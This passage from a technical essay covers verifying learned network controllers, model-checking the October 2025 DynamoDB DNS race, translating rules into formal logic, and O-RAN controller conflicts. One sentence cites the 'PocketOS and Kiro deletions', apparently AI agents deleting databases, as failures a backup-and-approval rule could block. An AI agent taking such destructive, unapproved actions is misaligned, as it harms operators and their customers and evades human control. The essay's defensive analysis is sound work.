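- *y* = *h*₁ − *h*₂ − 1

The sender must not speed up when the delay is 20 to 40 milliseconds and the loss is at most 4%. *P* is therefore 2 ≤ *d* ≤ 4 and 0 ≤ *l* ≤ 4, and *Q* is *y* > 0.

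An exact solver considers the positive and negative cases of each neuron's sum separately. Here only the first neuron's sum can be negative. If *d* ≥ *l*, then *y* = (*d* − *l*) − (*d* + *l*) − 1 = −2*l* − 1, which is at most −1. If *d* < *l*, then *h*₁ is zero and *y* = −(*d* + *l*) − 1, which is below −5. The network therefore meets the requirement. But each extra neuron can double the number of cases. With 48 neurons there can be 2⁴⁸, or about 280 trillion, and the solver may run out of time.

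Interval bounds avoid the separate cases by passing a whole range of values through each layer:

1. *d* − *l* is between 2 − 4 = −2 and 4 − 0 = 4, so *h*₁ is between 0 and 4.
2. *d* + *l* is between 2 and 8, and so is *h*₂.
3. *y* is therefore between 0 − 8 − 1 = −9 and 4 − 2 − 1 = 1.

The check fails because the upper bound is 1, even though the true maximum is −1. The intervals leave out the fact that both neurons receive the same delay, so the bound combines *h*₁ = 4, which requires a delay of 40 milliseconds, with *h*₂ = 2, which requires 20. A controller that fails an interval check may therefore still satisfy the property, although passing the check proves that it does.

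Splitting the range makes the bounds tighter. For *d* between 2 and 3, the upper bound on *y* is 3 − 2 − 1 = 0, and for *d* between 3 and 4 it is 4 − 3 − 1 = 0, so the network now passes. Splitting takes a lot of computation when there are many inputs, because halving the range of each of 30 inputs creates about a billion combinations. The best current verifiers instead bound each neuron by a linear function of the inputs, which lets shared terms such as *d* cancel out. They split the problem into cases only where these bounds are still too loose.

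### One decision and a long run

*Towards Scalable Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Amir, Schapira and Katz, 2021) applied a tool called whiRL 2.0 to three learned controllers. Aurora sets a sender's rate, Pensieve chooses the resolution of a video stream, and DeepRM decides which job in a queue to start next. Aurora's network has 30 inputs (three statistics for each of its last ten decisions) and a single hidden layer of 48 neurons.

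The first version of whiRL had already shown that Aurora can slow down when network conditions are excellent. A single bad decision like this may do little harm if the next one corrects it, but a series of individually acceptable decisions can leave a sender stuck at a very low rate. Engineers therefore also need to check sequences of decisions, in which each action can affect the next input.

*Bounded model checking* links *k* copies of the network, one for each step, and searches for a violation within *k* steps of a starting state. It can find violations but cannot rule out one at step *k* + 1. To prove that Aurora eventually speeds up if excellent conditions persist, whiRL 2.0 uses a method called *k-induction*. Let *T*(*x*, *x*′) be true if the system can go from state *x* to state *x*′, and let *G*(*x*) be true if Aurora speeds up in state *x*. The solver searches for *k* consecutive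 states in which Aurora never speeds up:

*T*(*x*₁, *x*₂) ∧ … ∧ *T*(*x*ₖ₋₁, *x*ₖ) ∧ ¬*G*(*x*₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬*G*(*x*ₖ).

The solver looks for a sequence of *k* consecutive decisions, starting from any state, in which Aurora never speeds up. If no such sequence exists, Aurora speeds up at least once in every *k* consecutive decisions, however long the run lasts. If the solver finds one, the result is inconclusive, and the tool tries a larger *k*. For Aurora, *k* = 2 was enough, so under these conditions it never makes two decisions in a row without speeding up.

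| Controller | Requirement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Never slows down in excellent conditions | Violated |
| Aurora | Eventually speeds up if excellent conditions persist | Proved in seconds, with *k* = 2 |
| Aurora | Eventually slows down if poor conditions persist | Proved in about 4.5 hours, with *k* = 5 |
| Pensieve | Raises the resolution before the download ends if conditions are excellent | Violated |
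| Pensieve | Lowers the resolution before the download ends if conditions are poor | Proved in about 20 minutes, if each 4-second piece of video takes 4 to 15 seconds to download |
| DeepRM | Prefers to wait when no processors or memory are free | Violated |

Amir and colleagues proved that when all five jobs in the queue are identical, DeepRM always ranks starting the second job above waiting, even if the cluster is full. Individual tests could have found many examples of this behaviour without showing that it always happens under these conditions.

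The Aurora proofs guarantee less than their descriptions suggest. A controller that alternately cut its rate by 10% and raised it by 1% would satisfy the second requirement, even though its rate would fall by about 9% every two decisions. In the third requirement, "poor conditions" means that packets leave the sender at least twice as fast as they arrive, while delays stay close to their minimum. These conditions can occur in networks with little room for queues, but the proof does not cover networks with long queues.

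Amir and colleagues also showed why engineers have to repeat a proof after retraining. They trained several copies of Aurora on the same data until all earned similar rewards, but the copies followed different rules on unfamiliar inputs. Some responded to the ratio between the highest and lowest recent measurements of congestion, and others to the absolute values. Aurora's training leaves many inputs unfamiliar because, according to *Verifying the Generalization of Deep Learning to Out-of-Distribution Domains* (2024), it involves one sender on one link, mostly with little congestion.

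### Training a controller to pass

When verification fails, engineers can retrain the controller, but the retrained version may fail too. One response is to include the requirement in training. *Scenario-Assisted Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) added rules to Aurora's training to discourage it from continually raising its rate and taking bandwidth from other senders.

Yang, Saxena and colleagues (2024), in *C3*, went further by running a verifier at every training step. Their system, later renamed *Canopy*, builds on a learned controller called Orca. A standard algorithm, TCP Cubic, chooses the congestion window, which limits how much data can be in transit, and Orca's network multiplies the window by a factor between ¼ and 4. The researchers trained separate models for two properties:

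- *Performance*: the window must not grow when recent queueing delays have all been in the top quarter of their range, or shrink when they have all been in the bottom quarter.
- *Robustness*: an error of up to 5% in the measured delay must not change the window by more than 1%.

The verifier uses interval bounds to calculate the range of possible outputs, and the controller earns a reward equal to the share of this range that the property permits. The small network above, with its range from −9 to 1, would earn 0.9. This tells training whether the network is getting closer to a proof, which a yes-or-no verdict would not. The total reward is

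(1 − λ)*R* + λ*V*,

where *R* is Orca's usual reward, *V* is the verifier's reward and λ is 0.25 in the main tests.

To evaluate the result, Yang and colleagues divided the relevant range of delays into 50 slices at each time step and checked each slice separately.

| Average share of slices certified | C3 | Orca |
|---|---|---|
| Window does not grow at high delay | 54–69% | 24–44% |
| Window does not shrink at low delay | 67–75% | 14–43% |

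All 50 slices passed in 50% to 66% of time steps for the high-delay rule and in 62% to 71% for the low-delay rule. The robustness model passed completely in 44% to 70% of steps, compared with less than 5% for Orca.

The performance model also had 95th-percentile queueing delays 7% to 78% lower than Orca's, depending on the links. It used slightly more of the available bandwidth on links with small buffers, but 7.5% less on highly variable links with large buffers. Raising λ to 0.75 cut delays by a further 42% and bandwidth use by 10.1%. With noise of up to 5% added to the delay measurements, Orca's bandwidth use fell by as much as 18%, while the robustness model's fell by at most 2%. The verifier slowed training to about a fifth of its usual speed.

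C3 therefore makes violations less likely but does not rule them out. Some uncertified steps may be harmless, because interval bounds are loose. But even when a step is certified, the certificate covers only a range of delays, with the other measurements fixed at their current values. C3 also does not support properties of a sequence of decisions.

A simple safety filter could enforce the high-delay rule at every step by refusing to enlarge the window. Certified training has a clearer advantage for robustness, because a filter that receives only the noisy measurement cannot determine what the controller would have done with the correct one.

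### Copying the network into a readable policy

Engineers can also replace the neural network with something easier to check. *Interpreting Deep Learning-Based Networking Systems* (2019) describes Metis, which converts learned controllers such as Pensieve into decision trees. Metis records the neural network's actions in many states and fits a tree of yes-or-no questions to them, such as "Is more than 10 seconds of video stored?" The paper reports that the trees performed about as well as the larger neural networks.

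An engineer can read such a tree and follow the path to any decision. The tree is also much easier to verify, because each path covers a simple range of inputs and ends in a fixed action. If a property concerns only one decision at a time, verifying it for a tree with 200 endpoints takes 200 checks, one for each path.

However, the copy is only approximate. Suppose the network slows down whenever *d* + *l* exceeds 5. A tree that tests one measurement at a time can only approximate this diagonal boundary with a staircase, so some of its decisions near the boundary will differ from the network's. It may also differ from the network in states that were rare in the records. A proof about the tree does not necessarily hold for the network, so the operator has to deploy the tree itself. Differences between the two can then reduce performance, but they do not invalidate the proof.

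Metis could not convert some kinds of network, such as those with recurrent units, which carry information from one step to the next. Pensieve has fewer than 10 hidden layers, so the result may not extend to much deeper networks. A short program can be as readable as a tree, and engineers can sometimes obtain one without training a network first, as with AlphaEvolve's rule for ranking machines at Google.

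### How large a network verifiers can handle

The best evidence on scale comes from an annual competition for neural network verifiers. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that eight teams took part in 2025. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) gives the 2026 results for 13 tools.

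One long-standing test uses 300-neuron networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Some of its 186 queries originally took days or never finished, but in 2026 three tools answered all of them within a limit of 116 seconds per query. Another test covers networks for computer systems that have 33,000 to 37 million parameters, including ones that choose video resolution. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, proved all 194 properties, although the designers had simplified some of the networks for the competition.

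The largest network was VGGNet-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. α,β-CROWN proved 18 properties of it, and no other tool settled any beyond those. Each property concerned small changes to one particular image, sometimes to a single pixel, so the proofs cover only a tiny part of the possible inputs.

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. On two vision transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of 200 properties. Transformers are harder to verify because they combine more kinds of nonlinear operation. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs of all 200, but it gave 10 wrong answers in other tests. The designers of the transformer test had removed cases with known counterexamples, so the test was unlikely to reveal a false proof.

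Even networks trained for verification can be too hard to verify. Of two image classifiers in the 2026 report, the wider one was more accurate (85.4% against 83.5%), but the verifier certified fewer of its answers (60.3% against 66.0%). Even with a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, the verifier ran out of time on 14.3% of queries for the wider network and 6.6% for the other.

Verifiers also contain bugs. Eight of the 13 tools, including α,β-CROWN in one case, gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check.

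These methods are far from able to verify a full large language model. GPT-2, an early one, has 124 million parameters in its smallest version, fewer than VGGNet-16, but researchers have so far verified only parts of it. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies properties of individual attention layers, which combine information from different tokens. Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, checked how closely simpler networks reproduce individual layers of GPT-2 and other small models. They worked layer by layer because the verifiers "do not scale yet to the full model".

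Language models also accept far more varied inputs than Aurora. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different ten-token texts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) explains that, in the worst case, a verifier that can only run the model may have to try every text. A practical proof needs a set of inputs with a compact formal description, such as all texts that follow a certain grammar.

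Such a description is hard to write for an LLM agent. Aurora's inputs are a few statistics with clear meanings, so engineers can define "excellent conditions" as a range for each. They have no comparable way to define every log file that would not justify deleting a database. The desired property may also be false, since even small changes in wording can affect a model's output. Ladner and Althoff found that replacing one word with a synonym changed GPT-2's next-token prediction in 21% of cases. For now, operators who need a guarantee have to enforce it outside the LLM agent, by checking the actions it proposes.

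## When the specification or the model of the system is wrong

Checking an LLM agent's actions from outside works regardless of how the agent produces them. But as with solvers, verifiers, shields and backup controllers, the property is guaranteed only if the system model is accurate, the observed state is correct and the specification captures what people want. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a rule engine for LLM agents with a proven checking procedure, and similarly limits its guarantees to "the formal specification and trusted inputs".

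Suppose a controller must always keep at least one of two copies of a database running. Its model may be wrong because it omits a power supply that the two copies share. The observed state may be wrong because a copy listed as healthy has crashed. Or the specification may be wrong because it requires only that a copy be running, and both copies are running but reject every login. In each case, customers can lose access even though the controller reasons correctly.

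### The DynamoDB outage of October 2025

On the night of 19 October 2025, Amazon's DynamoDB database became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the outage to automation with no learned component.

Programs find DynamoDB through DNS, the internet's directory, which translates a service's name into the addresses of machines. Two kinds of program keep its entries up to date. The Planner monitors the load balancers, which spread requests over many servers, and regularly writes a new plan that lists which of them should receive traffic and how much. Three Enactors, each in a separate group of data centres, then copy the latest plan into DNS, one endpoint (a name that customers connect to) at a time. The outage began as follows:

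1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in use and started to apply it. It had to retry several endpoints and fell far behind.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor quickly applied one of them to every endpoint.
3. The second Enactor started its clean-up, which deletes plans much older than the one it has just applied.
4. At about the same time, the delayed Enactor reached DynamoDB's main regional endpoint and overwrote the new plan with its old one. It had checked the plan's age only once, at the start, and the result was now out of date.
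5. The clean-up deleted the old plan, which was now in use, and with it every address for the endpoint.

From 11:48 pm Pacific time, anyone who looked up DynamoDB's address received an empty answer. The next plan should soon have repaired this, but every update failed. The DynamoDB engineer Craig Howard explained why in a talk transcribed by Kazuya, in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. Each update also had to point a "rollback" record at the previously active plan, so that operators could return to it. That plan no longer existed, and the code could not handle a missing plan. Many of the team's repair tools also relied on the Enactors. Engineers restored the entries by hand at 2:25 am.

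By then the failure had spread to EC2, which rents out virtual servers. EC2 manages its physical machines through leases that it renews every few minutes using DynamoDB. Many leases had expired, and when the database came back, EC2 tried to renew so many at once that the attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this, but they limited incoming work, restarted the lease managers and restored the leases by 5:28 am.

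New virtual servers then started without working network connections because a backlog had delayed their configuration. Health checks on some load balancers failed even though the machines behind them were fine, so the automation took healthy capacity out of service until engineers disabled automatic removal at 9:36 am. The disruption ended at 2:20 pm, after fourteen and a half hours.

Two of the three conditions failed here. The delayed Enactor acted on an outdated observation, and the health checks reported healthy machines as broken. The designers had also expected an Enactor might install a slightly old plan, but Howard said they never imagined one so old.

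### What a model checker could have found

The property that failed is short:

**G** (plan *p* is active → *p* has not been deleted).

A model checker can test such an invariant by exploring every state that a model of the system can reach, including every order in which its programs can take their steps. Younas (2025), in *Reproducing the AWS Outage Race Condition with a Model Checker*, did this after the outage with the model checker Spin. The model had one Planner and two Enactors. In the violation that Spin found, the faster Enactor applied plan 4 and deleted plans 1 and 2, but kept plan 3 because it was recent enough. The slower Enactor then applied plan 3, after which the faster Enactor resumed its clean-up and deleted plan 3.

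Spin stored only 23,201 states before it found a violation of a closely related invariant. Howard said that a conventional test, by contrast, might run a million times without producing the order of events that causes the failure.

Younas removed the fault by making the critical steps indivisible, so that no other Enactor could act between them. In production, this could make Enactors wait for one another's slow updates. A less restrictive fix would need to check that a plan has not been deleted before an Enactor applies it, and that a plan is not active before the clean-up deletes it. Each check has to happen in the same transaction as the action it protects, because the original check failed by running too early.

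The result depends on how finely the model divides the work. *TLA+ Modeling of AWS outage DNS race condition* (2025) describes using ChatGPT to translate Younas's model into TLA+, another language for such models. The translation treated an Enactor's whole job as one indivisible step, which hid the fault. The author noticed because they already knew about the fault, and found it again after splitting the job into receiving, applying and cleaning up. If an engineer had built the first version before the outage, it would have seemed to prove that the faulty design was safe.

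DynamoDB's engineers had formal models of other parts of the database but not of the DNS automation. After the outage, they built one in TLA+ with help from Amazon's AI assistant Q and found that the original design was correct. The running code had come to differ from that design in small details over the years, so Howard doubted that an earlier model would have prevented the outage.

The team then had Q compare the model with the code running on the day of the fault. Some of the differences it found were harmless simplifications in the model, while others had led to the fault. The comparison was useful for finding errors, but it did not prove that the code and model agree. To keep such a proof relevant, engineers would have to repeat the comparison whenever the code changes.

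### Translating requests into plans

The rule "the active plan is never deleted" is easy to formalise, but most operating rules and requests are longer and vaguer, and a language model can lose part of their meaning when it translates them. For example, an operator might ask to return both servers of a web shop to the old release while keeping the shop online. If the translation gives the goal as "both servers run the old release" and omits that both should receive traffic again, a planner will drain server A, roll it back and return it to service, then drain server B and roll it back. The plan is valid because it meets the goal as written, but it leaves the shop with only one server receiving traffic.

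In *Planetarium*, Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues (2024) measured how often this kind of error occurs. They gave language models a PDDL domain file and a description of a simple task, such as stacking blocks, to translate into PDDL. They then compared each translation with a correct one, accepting any equivalent version. Of GPT-4o's translations, 94.4% could be solved by a planner, but only 24.8% represented the task correctly. The best result, 34.2%, came from Gemma 2 27B after training on such translations. Many errors came from models declaring object types that the supplied domain did not have, probably because published versions of the same puzzles include them.

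Dantas and colleagues rely on this range when they call specification the bottleneck for safe agents, but it comes from 2024 models, and newer ones do far better. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos and colleagues, 2026) tested models on samples of 60 tasks from the same benchmark, allowing each model up to three attempts with feedback but no worked examples.

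| Model | Translations with the right meaning |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 24.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B, trained on the task (2024) | 34.2% |
| GPT-4.1 mini (2026 test) | 26.7% |
| GPT-5.5 (2026 test) | 93.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026 test) | 100% |

Sixty correct answers out of 60 are still consistent with an error rate of up to about 5%. Error rates were similar when Balyo, Chrpa and Youngblood (2026), in *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL*, tested six models on goals that video game testers had written in their own words. All six models translated more than 92% of the goals correctly, and the best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 96%.

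Tasks with durations and quantities, which are common in infrastructure, are harder to judge. Opus 4.7 reproduced the reference file in only 25% of these cases and GPT-5.5 in 6.7%, although planners could solve nearly all the files they produced. A file that differs from the reference can still be correct, so the true accuracy could be much higher. Rosa and colleagues also had a language model compare the translations with the original text, but they agreed with only 13 of the 24 verdicts they checked by hand. In all these tests, the domain file was already correct. An operator would have to write that file too, and an error in it would affect every plan.

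### Automated Reasoning checks

AWS sells a service that translates whole policy documents into formal logic. Its announcement, *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (2025), advertises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses". The service checks what a chatbot tells people about a policy, such as whether a customer is entitled to a refund, but it could also check an agent's claim that a network change is allowed.

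*A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes a service that checks answers against a document. A language model first turns the document into a set of logical rules, *M*, which staff can inspect and correct. Three language models then separately translate each answer into premises *P* and a conclusion *C*. If the translations disagree, the service reports the answer as ambiguous. Otherwise, a solver searches for a counterexample, a case that satisfies *M*, *P* and ¬*C*. The answer is valid if none exists.

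Suppose the policy requires two approvals for any change except in an emergency, and the agent states that a change may proceed because one engineer has approved it. The solver returns one case in which this is true and one in which it is false. The agent can then add the missing fact of whether there is an emergency.

The company's 99% needs to be read alongside how often the service withholds approval. An and colleagues tested the service on 563 answers, three times each, using rules that no person had corrected. It made 10 wrong approvals in 1,689 decisions. They define *soundness* as the share of all decisions that are not wrong approvals, so the service scored 99.4%, and a service that never approved anything would score 100%. The tested service withheld approval in 89% of decisions, including 962 of the 1,131 about correct answers.

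| Method | Wrong approvals | Share of correct answers approved | Share of approvals that were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solver, three agreeing translations | 10 | 14.9% | 5.6% |
| Solver, one translation | 27 | 28.0% | 7.8% |
| Three agreeing language-model judges, no solver | 30 | 32.4% | 7.6% |
| One language-model judge with extended reasoning | 49 | 55.0% | 7.3% |

The solver with three translations made the fewest wrong approvals largely because it approved so few answers. The answers it did approve were only slightly more likely to be correct than those approved by a language model alone. The solver's advantage is that it shows which rules it used, so a person can find the faulty one.

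Several hours spent correcting the rules for an airline's refund policy by hand raised the share of correct answers approved from 25% to 45.5% and cut wrong approvals from two to zero, though the test covered only 62 answers. Some questions that came up had no answer in the policy's text. The policy offers a refund after a five-hour delay, for example, but doesn't make clear whether passengers who flew anyway can claim it. In a separate test on policies from six businesses, a language model revised its rejected answers using the solver's feedback, and approvals rose from 9% to 46% after three rounds.

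A valid result covers only what the rules can express. AWS's *What are Automated Reasoning checks in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails?* gives the example of a student who claims to be allowed to hand in homework late "because I have a fake doctor's note". If the policy has no variable for whether a note is genuine, the service may return a valid result. The service only reports its findings, so the operator needs another program to block anything. Each check takes 5 to 15 seconds on average, which is acceptable before a planned change but too slow for most control loops.

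### Finding a wrong translation

An example can often reveal a misreading more easily than a formula. Consider the rule "Deleting a database requires a backup and approval from a manager or the on-call engineer's consent." It has at least two readings:

- *R*₁: backup ∧ (manager ∨ engineer)
- *R*₂: (backup ∧ manager) ∨ engineer

A solver can look for a request that only one of the two translations permits. Here it finds a deletion that has the on-call engineer's consent but no backup and no manager's approval, which *R*₂ permits and *R*₁ forbids. The person who wrote the rule can probably say at once whether that deletion should go ahead, even if they cannot read logic. Automated Reasoning checks return such a case whenever two translations differ. The method misses a mistake that appears in every translation, which is likely when similar models produced them.

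A program can check a single formal translation by translating it back into English, formalising the English again and using a solver to compare the two formal versions. Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) tested this method on Texas statutes in *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, using Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 for the translations. By an automatic measure, meaning drifted 1.4 to 2.5 times as much in rules that failed the comparison as in rules that passed. Passing is useful evidence that the translation is faithful, but a model that misreads a sentence the same way twice will also pass.

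A solver can also check a set of rules for contradictions and redundancy. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) reports such an audit of 64 safety requirements for dialysis machines, which found the set consistent and two requirements redundant. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) applies similar checks to an agent's written instructions after a language model has translated them into Cedar policies, and uses a second language model to judge the meaning. But consistent rules can still have the wrong meaning, and *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (2026), a survey, calls checking the meaning of a translation "an open challenge".

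### Learning invariants from past behaviour

Where nobody has written the rules down, a program can look for them in records of the system. It generates many candidate conditions, such as "*x* is never below 10" or "*a* always happens before *b*", and discards each one that the records contradict. Applied to the DynamoDB automation before the outage, it might have kept these:

- The active plan is never deleted.
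- The regional endpoint always has at least 100 addresses.
- No Enactor applies a plan more than five versions old.

(The numbers are invented.) The first is a real requirement. The second may only reflect the size of the service at the time, and enforcing it could cause a false refusal when engineers deliberately reduce capacity. The third is an unstated assumption of the design. Nothing in the records distinguishes the three, so an engineer has to review each candidate. A program that learns from records also treats long-standing faults as normal, and it cannot learn a rule about events that have never come close to happening.

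Other sources can fill some of these gaps. Howard's team gave its old design documents and code comments to Q, which suggested invariants for the TLA+ model. Such documents describe what the designers intended, including for situations that had not yet occurred.

### Monitoring the assumptions

A program can check whether an assumption holds while the controller runs, just as an operator might compare the heat in a server room with the maximum assumed in a safety filter. For DynamoDB, such a program could have compared the version of each Enactor's plan with the newest one just before every write, and stopped any Enactor whose plan was too far out of date.

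A controller's inputs also need monitoring. *CrossCheck* (2026) describes a monitor for the inputs of a wide-area network controller, such as its traffic estimates. It compares them with signals from the routers, using relationships that should hold in any network. For instance, the traffic that enters one end of a cable should match what leaves the other. In simulation, the monitor caught every case in which the estimates were off by 5% or more, and it raised no false alarms even when up to 30% of the router signals were missing or corrupted. It then ran beside a production controller for four weeks, without influencing it, and again raised no false alarms. It also caught the only input known to be wrong, but one case is too few to estimate how many wrong inputs it would miss. The designers kept the monitor small and separate from the controller, so one bug is less likely to affect both.

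The operator also has to decide what happens when an assumption fails. An alarm alone may achieve little. During the DynamoDB outage, one alarm pointed directly at the cause, but hundreds of others went off too, and engineers needed 15 minutes to sort through them. Freezing the system is often better. Once engineers knew that the same fault could occur elsewhere, they switched off the DNS automation in every region and left the existing entries in place. Customers could still connect, but the automation could no longer add capacity. The automation was running again in every region by 28 October.

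Monitoring cannot cover assumptions that nobody has noticed. AWS had designed its customer support site to bypass an account database if the database stopped responding. In the outage, the database responded with invalid data, so the site did not bypass it and locked out legitimate users.

### How much a few invariants could prevent

The support site illustrates a broader objection to formal methods, that most harm lies outside any specification. Engineers write rules against failures they anticipate, but the worst outages tend to involve others. Rules about DNS plans don't cover EC2's leases, the backlog of network settings or the health checks that removed working machines. A specification that covered all of these would be about as complicated as the infrastructure, and just as likely to contain mistakes. The objection is even stronger for LLM agents, which can cause the same harm through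 commands that nobody has listed.

A rule can prevent a disaster without describing all of it. The lease failures and everything after them followed from the empty DNS entry. If the clean-up had refused to delete the active plan, DynamoDB would have run on an old plan until an Enactor replaced it, probably with little effect on customers. Such a rule also blocks the deletion whether the cause is a delayed Enactor, a typing error or an LLM agent.

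Other rules of this kind are just as short. AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity a load balancer can remove when health checks fail, which will contain the damage if the checks are wrong again. The rule about backups and approval fits in one line and might have prevented the PocketOS and Kiro deletions.

These examples benefit from hindsight, as Younas acknowledges about his own model. They come from well-documented outages with a clear trigger, so they do not show what share of all outages a short list would prevent. A fair test would fix the list first, then count the later outages it would have stopped and the legitimate actions it would have blocked. Until someone runs that test, the better-supported claim is that rules about a few irreversible or far-reaching actions are easy to write and check, and would have stopped some very expensive failures. Such rules do not protect against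 a slow loss of service in which every action is permitted.

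## Several controllers acting on the same infrastructure

An action can pass every check and still cause harm if another controller acts at the same time. Suppose a link can carry 10 gigabits per second and now carries 5, and two controllers each prepare to add 3. Each verifies that 5 + 3 = 8 is below 10, and then both act, which raises the demand to 11 and overloads the link.

Both checks are correct, but each proves only that one action is safe if nothing else changes, and the other controller's action breaks that condition. The race in AWS's DNS automation similarly happened because a check was out of date by the time of the action. A safety margin does not necessarily help. Both checks would still have passed if both controllers had been required to keep the load at or below 8.

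### Making the check and the action one step

Engineers can prevent the overload by ensuring that nothing relevant changes between a controller's check and its action. One way is a *lock*, which only one controller can hold at a time. A takes the lock, reads the load, adds 3 and releases the lock. B then takes it, reads a load of 8 and does not add 3. Controllers have to wait for the lock, so if each change holds it for 200 milliseconds, the link can accept at most five changes a second. If A crashes while holding the lock, B cannot act at all. Locks therefore usually expire, but a slow controller may then act after its lock has passed to another. To prevent this, the equipment has to reject commands sent under an expired lock.

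With a *reservation*, a controller claims capacity before using it. A shared ledger grants A's request for 3 and has 2 left, so it refuses B's request for 3, though B can still reserve 2. A then doesn't have to move the traffic immediately, but the reserved capacity sits idle until A uses it or the reservation expires. If the ledger fails, controllers can use what they have already reserved but cannot claim more.

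A *single point of commitment* is a program that makes all the changes. The controllers only send it proposals, a separation of proposal from execution that Zhang and colleagues recommend. The program checks each proposal against the latest state and carries it out or rejects it before considering the next. It can also apply constraints that the individual controllers do not have. But every change needs a message to this program, which may take too long for a 10-millisecond radio loop, and if the program fails, all changes stop. The operator can run several copies that approve each change by majority vote. This takes more messages, and if a fault splits the network, the side with fewer copies cannot change anything.

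All these methods must account for changes that the measurements do not show yet. If the load measurement is 30 seconds old, B will still read 5 after A has acted, even if the two take turns.

### Conflicts in Open RAN

Taking turns does not help when controllers have opposing goals. This is a common problem in Open RAN, meaning mobile networks that follow the O-RAN architecture, where an operator can install control applications from different companies on one platform. *xApps* run in O-RAN's loop of 10 milliseconds to a second, and *rApps* run in the slower loop. Suppose one xApp raises a cell's transmission power to improve coverage and another lowers it to save energy. Even with a lock, each would undo the other's change when its turn came.

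The O-RAN Alliance, which writes the standards, distinguishes three kinds of conflict:

- In a *direct conflict*, two applications control the same parameter, such as the transmission power.
- In an *indirect conflict*, they control different parameters that, in the definition used by *Towards xApp Conflict Evaluation with Explainable Machine Learning and Causal Inference* (2025), influence the same performance measure. For example, one application changes an antenna's tilt, and more calls drop even though another application is adjusting other settings to prevent dropped calls.
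- In an *implicit conflict*, the connection is hidden. Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz (2026), in *AI-Powered Conflict Management in Open RAN*, describe an application that moves users from a busy cell to its neighbours while another lowers the neighbours' power. The users end up with a weak signal.

*xApp Distillation* (Erdol, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes O-RAN's standard remedies, which are simple rules. In a direct conflict, the platform applies one application's action and ignores the other's. In an indirect conflict, it monitors network performance and restores the previous setting if performance falls. Ignoring an action discards any useful information behind it. Restoring a setting helps only after users have had worse service, and the platform has to work out which change was responsible. This can be difficult because, as Wadud and colleagues note, a small change in power may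 cause failed handovers between cells seconds later.

Erdol and colleagues propose merging the applications instead. They recorded the decisions of two trained xApps and used them to train a single model that controls everything the two had controlled. With the merged model, users' data rates in a small simulated city area fell below 10 megabits per second 83% less often than with two jointly trained xApps under O-RAN's rules. Merging removes conflicts between the original applications, but the merged model has no hard constraints of its own, and the operator would have to retrain it to add another application.

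### Measured effects

*PACIFISTA* (Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues, 2024) ran a throughput application and an energy-saving application together on a network emulator. The allocation of radio resources swung back and forth. Throughput was about half of what the throughput application achieved alone, and the network used more resources than with the energy-saving application alone. Both applications were artificial and drew their allocations at random around fixed averages, so the size of the loss depends on the averages the researchers chose. The paper also reports a 16% loss of throughput with two applications whose goals were similar.

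Sultana, Adamczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental evaluation of xApp Conflict Mitigation Framework in O-RAN*, used real radio signals, one base station and three phones. The base station divided its capacity between a priority group and an ordinary group. Every 10 seconds, one xApp set the shares according to the number of phones in each group, and another set them equal. With one phone in each group, both xApps set each share to 50%. When a third phone joined the priority group, the first xApp's formula gave that group 58%, which conflicted with the second xApp's 50%.

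The researchers then added a rule that always rejected the second xApp's decision in a conflict. The standard deviation of the phones' data rates fell by 78%, from 2.96 to 0.65 megabits per second, a convincing improvement in stability. The average rate rose from 14.2 to 15.1 megabits per second, but this could be chance, because averages for individual runs ranged from about 11 to 18. Switching off the second xApp would have worked equally well in this test, because its decisions were either the same as the first's or rejected.

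More selective methods try to intervene only when a conflict matters. *Confidence-Aware xApp Conflict Triage in Open RAN* (Wadud, Golpayegani and Afraz, 2026) simulates 13 base stations with a coverage xApp and an energy xApp that both set transmission power. Its method predicts the weakest signal after both changes, with an error margin of 3.36 decibels based on past prediction errors. If the signal would stay above its limit even with the largest expected error, both changes go ahead. If it would fall below the limit even with a favourable error, the method blocks or reduces the cut in transmission power. Otherwise, it delays the cut for up to two half-second cycles.

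| Policy | Throughput (Mbit/s) | Energy used (joules) | Share of decisions with the signal below its limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 68.4 | 4,513 | 92.8% |
| Coverage xApp always wins | 76.8 | 4,426 | 78.5% |
| Selective method | 80.2 | 4,396 | 58.2% |

The selective method did best on all three measures, but it did not enforce the limit. Its statistical guarantee covers only conflicts in which it lets both changes through, 19 of 400 in one run. The reported 30% reduction in interventions excludes the 101 power cuts it held back. If these count as interventions, it intervened in 381 of the 400 conflicts, a reduction of less than 5%.

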